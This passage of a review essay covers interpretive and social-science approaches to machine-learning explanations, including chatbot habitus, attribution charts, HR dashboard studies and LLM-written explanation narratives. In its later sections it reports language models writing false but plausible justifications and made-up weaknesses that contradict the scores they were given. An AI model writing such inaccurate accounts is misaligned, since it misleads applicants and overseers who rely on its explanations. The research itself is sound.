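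The list of failures is also long, since the network was wrong about 49% of some 35,000 test comments, or around 17,000. Researchers could test whether these comments are more ambiguous than the rest by showing several readers the same set of comments, including some that the network got right and some that it got wrong. If the readers disagreed with each other more about the comments it got wrong, failure would be a useful sign of ambiguity.

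Munk and colleagues argue that for their purpose it hardly matters that nobody can explain the network, because they want it to find situations, not supply rules. Attribution could still help sort the failures. If the prediction "angry" depended on a misspelt name, the ethnographer could skip the comment. If it depended on an insult, she could look into why someone insulted a prince and laughed. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that she has to do that work herself. She would have to read the rest of the thread, learn how people on that page usually talk about the royal family, and if possible ask the writer.

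### Deciding what counts

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt builds on the Thick Machine in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2023). She mainly argues that people have to decide what counts as an instance of something before they can count it. To count the cups in a building, someone must first decide whether to include a small glass used for espresso or a cup used only for soup. The right answer depends on why they are counting. A caterer planning a coffee break would include the espresso glasses, while a potter estimating the demand for ceramics wouldn't.

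Developers make the same kind of decision when they choose a proxy for "fraudulent behaviour" or "inability to repay a loan". Hildebrandt says they usually choose pragmatically, from data that are available and cheap. Developers also decide what to do when experts disagree about the right label for a training example, as radiologists may about an X-ray. They can use techniques to smooth out the disagreement, though the disagreement may be the most important thing to know about that X-ray. An attribution computed afterwards divides a prediction of the smoothed label among the features, so it can't show what the experts disagreed about.

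The emoji reactions illustrate her argument. Facebook offered one button for laughter, so embarrassed, contemptuous and delighted laughter all counted as the same reaction. Even a perfectly accurate network would predict "haha" for all three, and a perfect attribution would list the words that led to that prediction.

The argument applies to every count, so it doesn't discredit any particular one, but it gives people affected by a model something specific to ask about. In Hildebrandt's view, the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires should cover the choice of proxies, and those who stand to gain or lose should have a say in what their actions are taken to mean.

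Hildebrandt also distinguishes causes from reasons. Suppose a judge convicts someone of murder and explains the verdict by saying that his own wife had left him and his breakfast was bad. These events may have caused the conviction, but they don't justify it, and a higher court would overturn a conviction that lacked legally valid reasons. Similarly, an attribution identifies what in an application led to a refusal, but the bank still has to show that the refusal was lawful.

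Like Munk and colleagues, Hildebrandt wants people to treat a model's errors as signs that a case needs explaining. When fraud-detection software flags an unusual transaction, for example, people would find out what the customer was doing before suspecting her. The proposal is harder to apply when no one learns the true outcome. A company that rejects an applicant never finds out how she would have done the job, so it can't identify mistaken rejections. It could instead look for applicants about whom the model and an experienced recruiter disagree.

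### Habitus in chatbots

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people's tastes are connected to their social position. He used the term habitus for the lasting dispositions and tastes that people acquire from that position. A taste also gets its meaning from its relation to other tastes. For instance, music can only be middlebrow among people who already distinguish highbrow from lowbrow.

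The sociologist Massimo Airoldi applied the concept of habitus to algorithms in his book *Machine Habitus* (2022). In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations* (2025), Rama and Airoldi look for habitus in what chatbots write. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika (a chatbot sold as a companion), asking them to impersonate people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, hairdressers and construction workers. They found regular differences by class in the lifestyles and tastes the chatbots gave these characters, and report that the design of each system partly shaped the results.

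The interviews show how chatbots portray class when instructed to play a part. Calling this habitus requires a further argument, because a novelist can write a convincing hairdresser and a convincing professor without having the tastes of either. Echániz Jiménez (2025), in *Artificial Linguistic Habitus*, makes the stronger claim that language models internalise existing social structures and reproduce them. If they do, the tastes they attribute to different classes should resemble those of real people in those classes.

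In the preprint *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 9,249 people who had answered an American survey on the arts in 2012. For each person, they told a model to be someone of the same age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and type of area, and asked which of 17 kinds of music that person liked. They did this 30 times per person with GPT-4.1 and 15 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all models from early 2025, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

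The real respondents liked about four of the 17 genres on average, and the simulated ones liked seven or eight. Only 19% of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82% of those simulated by GPT-4.1. The associations between tastes also differed. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, liking blues and liking classic rock had an association of 0.40 in the survey and 0.04 in the simulations. For hip-hop and bluegrass, the figures were 0.07 and 0.61.

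The result for income is the most relevant to habitus. In the survey, income had almost no connection with liking classical music (a coefficient of 0.006) once Ma and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics. In the simulations, the coefficient was 0.096 higher, and jazz and opera were also more strongly associated with high incomes. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the mid-20th-century hierarchy of high and low taste, which has since weakened in the United States.

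This counts against the idea that the models reproduce the current tastes of social classes. A simpler interpretation is that they reproduce familiar descriptions of class, many of which are out of date. However, the instructions stated each person's income just before asking about music, which may have suggested that income was relevant. Researchers could test this by leaving income out, or by describing the person's daily life instead.

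A defender of the concept could also say that the chatbot itself has the habitus, acquired from the texts and people that trained it. The evidence would have to be what a chatbot recommends when it isn't playing anyone and the user has revealed nothing about herself. Even then, the source of its tastes would be uncertain. *Autocompleting inequality* argues that developers use human judgements in later training to reshape how models reproduce inequality, and that commercial interests strongly influence this process. A chatbot's preference for inoffensive music might therefore reflect a company's wish to avoid complaints more than the class of the people who wrote its training texts.

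Ma and colleagues also compared simulated tastes with those of real people across all 17 genres, and found that the simulations were slightly less accurate for richer, better-educated and white respondents. This doesn't fit the popular and plausible account that models imitate these groups best because they are better represented in the training text. For popular genres alone, however, the simulations were more accurate for white respondents.

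### Computational hermeneutics

Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. A central idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses a line of a poem to understand the whole poem, then uses the whole to understand the line better. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, propose using this tradition to evaluate AI systems that produce text, images and music. They object that developers usually treat culture as a variable to measure or a bias to remove.

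They identify three difficulties that any interpreter faces: meaning depends on context, several interpretations can be valid at once, and interpretations conflict. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, assume that each task has one correct answer. Kommers and colleagues recommend three changes:

- Benchmarks should be iterative. Testers should follow an exchange over several turns, because some behaviour only appears then. In one study they cite, chatbots began to build what looked like a relationship with the user only after multiple turns.
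- Benchmarks should include people. Testers should examine what a person and a system produce together, and ask people from the relevant culture to judge it.
- Benchmarks should measure cultural context. Testers should ask whether an answer is appropriate in a particular setting, and why. One existing benchmark, for example, contrasts the social norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos.

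For the hiring system, this would mean asking follow-up questions about the rejected applicant, having both recruiters and people who have cared for relatives judge the answers, and repeating the exercise for different employers. These are sensible steps, and a company could take them without accepting the rest of the theory.

The theoretical claims are less convincing. Kommers and colleagues say that language models themselves "do" interpretation, though not as people do. They describe models as plural because several next words may be legitimate. But "big" and "large" may both be likely next words without being two interpretations, and a single likely word, such as "brilliant" in the comment about the bus, can have two meanings. They also describe self-attention, which updates a model's representation of each word using the other words, as the hermeneutic circle in action. Both involve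 moving between parts and a whole, but a reader can also give reasons for preferring one interpretation of the poem to another, and self-attention alone doesn't provide such reasons.

### Telling a sound interpretation from a plausible story

Kommers and colleagues ask how anyone knows that an interpretation is good. They answer that hermeneutics provides the justification, but their three recommendations wouldn't settle a dispute between two interpretations of the same comment.

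Critics of interpretive work often point out that several readings fit the same evidence. The writer who liked autumn leaves may have added "haha" because she was embarrassed or because she wanted to sound friendly. Both could be true, in which case the readings don't conflict. When readings compete, they usually imply different things about evidence nobody has examined yet. If she was embarrassed, she would probably leave out the "haha" when telling a close friend. An interpretation that implies nothing beyond the comment it explains can't turn out to be wrong, which makes it less trustworthy.

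Another worry is that two ethnographers may study the same community and return with different accounts. Munk and colleagues accept that anthropologists can't formally explain how a situation begins to make sense to them. But scientists don't need to repeat how someone arrived at an idea if they can repeat the test of it. Other researchers could test Rama and Airoldi's finding by removing every mention of occupation from the interviews and asking people who don't know the theory to guess the character's class. They could also repeat the interviews with newer chatbots. If these tests succeeded, they would confirm that chatbots portray classes differently, but leave open whether habitus is the right word for the difference.

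Interpretation also gives the analyst authority to say what other people's behaviour means. Ethnographers can respond by checking their interpretations with the people they describe, and Hildebrandt's proposal would give people a say in how a system classifies them. Whether those people agree is valuable evidence, but it can't always be decisive. A recruiter who penalises carers may deny it, and someone who wrote an insult may later claim it was a joke.

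The last objection is that some of this research is ordinary quantitative work labelled as interpretive. A network that predicts emojis from word weights is a classifier, and Munk and colleagues say they didn't ask a computer to write a thick description. They could have measured the 51% accuracy without reading any comments, but they couldn't have made their suggestions about embarrassment and contempt that way. Those suggestions are the interpretive part of the study, and they are untested. Quantitative work that isn't interpretation can still be useful to an interpreter, as Ma and colleagues' comparison is for anyone who wants to apply habitus to chatbots.

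### Testing two readings of a career gap

Suppose the company's hiring system is a language model that scores applications from 0 to 10, and it gives a technician a 6 without a career gap and a 2 with one. Two analysts disagree about why the score drops. One says the model treats the gap as a sign of weak commitment, and the other says it treats the gap as a sign of outdated skills. They can test this by keeping the résumé the same and changing the setting so that the gap would mean something different to an informed reader.

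The technician was out of work from March 2023 to April 2024. The analysts add one of these sentences to the model's instructions:

- **Recent closure:** A factory closure in early 2023 left most of the region's technicians without work for about a year.
- **Old closure:** The same sentence, with 2013 instead of 2023.
- **Full retraining:** The employer gives every new technician six months of training in current methods.
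- **Safety training:** The employer gives every new technician a day of training in fire safety.

After the recent closure, being out of work is weak evidence about a person's commitment, but their skills may still have faded. Full retraining makes faded skills matter less and gives the employer no evidence about commitment. The other two sentences are controls that use similar words but shouldn't change what this gap means.

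The analysts run the model with and without the gap in every setting and compare the deductions. They need both versions because an added sentence may raise everyone's score. Each reading predicts a different pattern:

| What the model responds to | Recent closure | Old closure | Full retraining | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak commitment | Smaller deduction | No change | No change | No change |
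| Outdated skills | No change | No change | Smaller deduction | No change |
| The gap itself, in any setting | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Any mention of closures or training | Smaller deduction | Smaller deduction | Smaller deduction | Smaller deduction |

Suppose that with the recent closure the model gives 6.5 without the gap and 5 with it. The applicant's score has risen by 3 points, but half a point of that rise also occurs without the gap. The deduction for the gap has therefore fallen from 4 to 1.5. If the deduction stays near 4 in the other settings, the results fit the commitment reading, though they could have contradicted it, and they contradict the skills reading.

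An attribution can show this result if analysts compute it separately in each setting. The gap's attribution is −4 in the original setting and −1.5 after the closure. If they instead treat the added sentence as another feature, Shapley's rule gives the gap the average of the two, −2.75, which hides the change they were looking for.

The analysts should write down their predictions beforehand, including how large a change would count, and use many résumés, since language models also respond to small differences in wording. They may still have overlooked a reading. Perhaps the model treats the gap as a sign that the applicant has a relative to care for and will be absent again. The recent closure would reduce that deduction too, because it offers another reason for the gap. The analysts could separate this reading from weak commitment by adding a setting in which the employer says it can easily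 cover long absences. Thinking of such readings takes knowledge of how employers and applicants talk about gaps, which is where an ethnographer could contribute most.

To find out what recruiters think, the company could give them the same résumés and settings, with each recruiter seeing only one version. If the recruiters deducted less after the recent closure but the model didn't, the commitment reading would be right only about the recruiters. The model would be penalising people for gaps that the recruiters would have excused.

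## How people read meaning into attribution scores

Suppose the company sends the rejected applicant only the line "career gap: −4", and she concludes that the model doubts her commitment. The score shows only how much the gap counted against her, so the doubt is her own interpretation. The two analysts tested that reading by varying the setting, but she can't rerun the model.

### Causes and intentions

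In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people some animated shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as if they had emotions and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people treat the outputs of machine-learning models in the same way. They distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the events that led to an output, from social attribution, which assigns beliefs and goals to whatever produced it. For example, some translation software keeps translating "doctor" with masculine forms. Tracing this to the way the output depends on the text is causal attribution, while saying the software believes all doctors are men is social attribution.

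Jacovi and Goldberg take the distinction from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on how people explain things to each other. Miller describes explanation as a social exchange, so what a listener understands depends on the context. People also tend to explain why one thing happened rather than another, as with Mary's grade, and they often don't state the alternative. If the company doesn't state its reference, the applicant has to guess whom it compared her with.

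Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that readers also fill in whatever else an explanation leaves out. In their example, debris covers the camera of a self-driving car, and the car's software mistakes a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car speeds up, hits a hidden bump and crashes into a wall. An attribution could correctly show that the car's speed depended on the sign. But someone who saw only that might conclude that the software recognised the 20 km/h limit and ignored it, because the attribution doesn't show how the software classified the sign.

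Technical training doesn't prevent this. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without that background attributed human-like thinking to an AI system after reading explanations of its behaviour. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

### A faithful highlight and a false reason

Highlighting is the simplest form of attribution for text, because it only divides the words into important and unimportant ones. Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems in which a selector highlights part of the text and a predictor makes the decision from the highlighted words alone. Researchers usually consider such a highlight faithful because the predictor received nothing else.

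Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system of this kind that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly classifies this one as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a better sign of a negative review than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". The developers trained the selector to imitate people's highlights, and people tend to avoid giving a country as their reason. The selector therefore highlights "disappointed", but only when "Iran" has already led it towards a negative classification. The predictor learns that a highlighted "disappointed" nearly always goes with a negative review, so it classifies this review as negative.

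The highlight correctly identifies the only word the predictor received. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the system misjudged the reviewer's disappointment, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the model has an incentive "to lie and pretend it had made an innocent mistake", which is itself a social attribution. Training rewarded the selector for accurate decisions and human-looking highlights, which is enough to explain the result.

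Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights in real systems could carry information that readers wouldn't notice. They trained a separate model to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one film-review classifier, the guesses were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the system's own predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

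### Misreading the colours

A highlight can also mislead when it carries no hidden information. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews. The researchers shaded the words in randomly chosen strengths of red, but presented the shading as a measure of each word's importance to a model that classified the reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, the workers rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

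The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings, and ratings drifted upwards as the experiment went on. The study shows that people gave different ratings to equally shaded words for reasons unrelated to the model. It can't measure how wrong anyone was, because there is no correct rating for a given shade.

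The result closest to social attribution is that participants gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than to neutral ones of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants partly replaced the question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what would have mattered to them. Some comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, being "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". A model might well depend on a full stop, and an attribution should help people notice surprising dependencies like this.

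The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and word length and sentence length again affected the ratings. Word length also affected the ratings in a third experiment, which used integrated gradients from a real model instead of random shades.

In a follow-up with 100 participants, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the shading of one word also affects how important the next word seems. When the shades were random, a strongly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important in the phrase "New York". A strongly shaded neighbour that wasn't part of the same phrase made a word seem less important. The pattern changed when the researchers used SHAP values instead of random shades, so a designer couldn't easily correct for it. The researchers say the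 study shows that such effects exist in one common setting but doesn't estimate their size elsewhere.

### Adding up the bars

Charts of numerical features seem easier to read. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict a model's output from five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw an importance chart, which showed the size of each feature's contribution, and others saw an attribution chart, which also showed its direction.

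Twenty students first thought aloud while doing the task. With the attribution chart, they all used roughly the same strategy of adding up the bars on each side and choosing the larger total. The importance chart did not show each feature's direction, and their strategies varied. Some guessed the directions from earlier examples and then added up the bars. Others looked for earlier cases with similar values on the features with the longest bars. A few ignored the values and looked for patterns in the bars, such as "vinegar taint matters more than alcohol". Looking for such patterns is a poor strategy because the same importance can result from a high or a low value.

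The researchers then tested 335 people online and inferred each person's strategy by fitting simulated strategies to their answers. Among those shown the importance chart, between 22% and 35%, depending on the dataset, seemed to ignore it and rely on a few features they had learned to watch.

Participants with attribution charts predicted the model's output significantly better than those without an explanation, and slightly better than those with importance charts. This is good evidence that people can read a signed chart, but weaker evidence that they understand the model. Because SHAP attributions satisfy completeness, participants can nearly get the output by adding up the bars. If the rejected applicant knows that the reference scored 6 and that the gap received −4, she can work out her score of 2 without knowing why gaps count.

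In a harder test, the researchers took the charts away. People who had learned with either kind of chart still did better than those who had never seen one, so they had learned something about how the features affected the output.

Two choices in the study probably made misreadings less likely. First, the researchers replaced labels such as "low quality" with neutral ones and chose subjects about which participants had few expectations, whereas recruiters and job applicants have many expectations about career gaps. Second, they used a comprehension test to exclude 165 people, a third of everyone they recruited, while the company can't exclude rejected applicants who misunderstand its chart.

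### What HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested explanations on people who might use them at work. They recreated a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants and showed it to 410 human resources managers in Germany. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Important features** listed what had influenced each candidate's rank, such as expected salary, without giving the size or direction of the influence.
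- **What if** described a change that would alter the rank, such as five more years of experience.
- **Ranking criteria** gave the model's general rules, such as more than five years of experience.

The managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each version seemed. Each of the three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The managers also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation was added, grouped by how well the managers said they understood AI. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

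| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria are the clearest example of people feeling more informed than they were. The dashboard's average rating rose from 2.85 to 3.11, but understanding fell at every level of literacy.

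The one large improvement may partly reflect a low starting point. The managers with high literacy who later saw the important features began with an average of 1.98 correct answers, while similar managers in the other two groups averaged about 2.4, although everyone had seen the same dashboard at that stage. Kalff and Simbeck acknowledge that chance may have produced this difference. Measured from 2.4, the improvement would still be substantial, at about 1 point instead of 1.4.

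No group saw the original dashboard twice, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the declines. But either would have affected all three groups, so the differences between the explanations are more reliable than the changes within each group. The five statements measure how well managers read a dashboard, not whether they choose better candidates.

### Stories written around the scores

Since few people can interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, some developers have a language model turn the scores into a story. They typically ask it to connect the features to the decision through causes and effects. In earlier research, both lay readers and experts preferred these stories to the scores and found them easier to understand. But SHAP doesn't show causes and effects in a person's life, so the language model has to supply them from what it learned in training.

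In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens examined whether these stories treat social groups alike. They used four public datasets on borrowers, employees, school pupils and law students, and trained a model on each to predict an outcome such as failing to graduate. The models didn't receive protected attributes such as sex, race or age. From each dataset, the researchers took 100 people for whom the model had predicted an unfavourable outcome. They gave five language models each person's details and the three features that most influenced the prediction, with their SHAP values, and asked for an explanation of the decision.

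Each language model wrote about the same person under three conditions. The prompt either disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or replaced one of them with a different value. The researchers could then trace a difference between narratives to its source:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two groups, with attributes disclosed | The total difference between the groups |
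| Two groups, with attributes withheld | The part due to other facts about the people |
| The same people, with attributes disclosed or withheld | The effect of disclosure |
| The same people, with the true or the replaced attribute | The effect of that attribute's value |
| People from different groups, described as the same group | The effect of other facts when the stated group is the same |

They measured whether each narrative gave the features' values, directions and order correctly, which features it mentioned, and how positive its wording was. Another language model extracted the claims from the narratives, and 94 of the 100 extractions checked manually were entirely correct.

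The most common kind of error was a false but plausible claim. In the data on employees, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted chance of leaving. GPT-4o mini said it raised that chance in 37 of 39 narratives, explaining that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This was much the same reason that the applicant who read "career gap: −4" had supplied, and it contradicted the scores in GPT-4o mini's prompt.

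This error harmed younger employees most, because 69% of those aged 21 to 30 had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of older ones. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 34% of the narratives about younger employees and 67% of those about older ones. When the researchers described the younger employees as older, their figure fell only to 32%. The error therefore came from the employees' experience rather than their stated age, so hiding their age from the language model wouldn't prevent it.

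Some narratives included a made-up weakness to justify the decision. The researchers assigned pupils to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%. For a third of the pupils in the sample, the three most influential features had all lowered the predicted risk, but it was still above 10%. An accurate narrative could have explained that the threshold was low. Instead, some narratives for pupils who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

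The protected attributes affected what the narratives mentioned. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that the decision hadn't used protected attributes in 38% of its narratives about non-white law school applicants and 12% of those about white applicants. Describing the non-white applicants as white reduced the first figure to 10%. The disclaimer was true, but the narratives had a 250-word limit, and those with a disclaimer explained less. Narratives about non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less influential features when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it didn't.

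Differences in tone were smaller. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, but only when told their sex. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. This means about 69% of the emotionally loaded words were positive for boys and 72% for girls, a difference that a pupil reading a single narrative would be unlikely to notice.

Van den Bulck and colleagues report 59 significant differences. They corrected for chance findings within many small batches of tests but not across all of them, so a few of the 59 may be due to chance. The examples about experience and race are more convincing than the total because the effects are large and several comparisons point to the same source.

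The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups. When the prompt also withheld the protected attributes, their narratives showed no significant differences between groups at all, though small ones would be easy to miss with only 100 people sampled per dataset. Neither using a more faithful model nor withholding the attributes was enough alone. Withholding them sometimes made a weaker model worse. Without them, GPT-4o mini more often told employees who had outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that they might lack confidence.

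The researchers didn't test how people read the narratives. An applicant who received one would have trouble spotting a plausible falsehood, because she would have no scores to check it against.

### Making the expected reading true

One response to these problems is to find out how people will interpret an explanation, then design the system so that this interpretation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg say that readers may take a highlight to be a summary on which the system based its decision, or evidence for a decision it had already made. A system that selects the highlight before making its decision can't guarantee that either interpretation is correct, because the selection step may already have determined the decision.

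They propose reversing the order. The predictor first makes a decision from the whole text. The selector then highlights some words, and the system checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. Readers can therefore correctly take the highlight as evidence supporting the decision.

This guarantee doesn't establish that a word was the main reason for a decision. In the film review, the predictor could classify the full text as negative because of "Iran" and also classify "disappointed" alone as negative. "Disappointed" would then pass the check and be real evidence for the decision, but a reader who took it as the main reason would be mistaken. To prevent that, the company would have to remove "Iran" and see whether the decision changed. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate their method with examples, which can't show whether it improves anyone's understanding.

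There is better evidence for simpler changes in how software displays the scores. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing coloured words with bar charts removed the effect of word length. The CoAX study suggests that people read a chart more consistently when it shows each feature's direction. Both changes help readers see what the scores contain, but the applicant could still decide that −4 means weak commitment.

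Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues recommend letting people question the system. In their view, an explanation succeeds if the reader's idea of how the system works still fits when she sees more of its behaviour. Questioning the system would let the applicant run the kind of test that the two analysts ran. However, a reader who tries too few cases can still hold a consistent but false idea, and the proposal is conceptual, with no user study to support it. The "what if" version of the recruiting dashboard gives the proposal little support, since that version didn't significantly improve understanding in any group. But those managers could only read about a change that the designers had chosen and couldn't try one of their own.

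### Adding social context

The other response is to tell readers more about the social context that gives the features their meaning. The company could explain that many people with career gaps were caring for relatives, or that recruiters disagree about what a gap implies. This could correct the applicant's assumption that a gap generally signals weak commitment, and help a recruiter question the deduction.

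The closest evidence concerns specialist knowledge rather than social context. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that places attributions from three methods beside rules extracted from the same model, so that experts can compare both with their own knowledge of the subject. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI had more difficulty connecting the rules to the attributions. The opinions of three people can suggest changes to the display but can't establish that it improves understanding.

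The recruiting dashboard is another reason for caution, because its ranking criteria were accurate general information and still reduced the number of correct answers. Social context can also mislead people about what the model used. If the company prints "many people with gaps were carers" beside −4, the applicant may conclude that the model penalised her for being a carer, although the model received only the length of the gap. GPT-4o mini made a similar mistake with pupils whose prompts described their health as poor. It sometimes told them that their health had affected the outcome, even though the prompt stated that the prediction hadn't used it.

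An experiment could measure both the benefit and the risk. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see the attribution alone, the attribution with the sentence about carers, or both with a statement that the model receives only the length of the gap. All readers would judge the same claims as true, false or impossible to tell. One claim might be that most people with gaps were unwilling to work, and another that the model deducts more points from carers than from others with equally long gaps. The added context would be worth including if it helped readers reject the first claim without leading more of them to accept the second.
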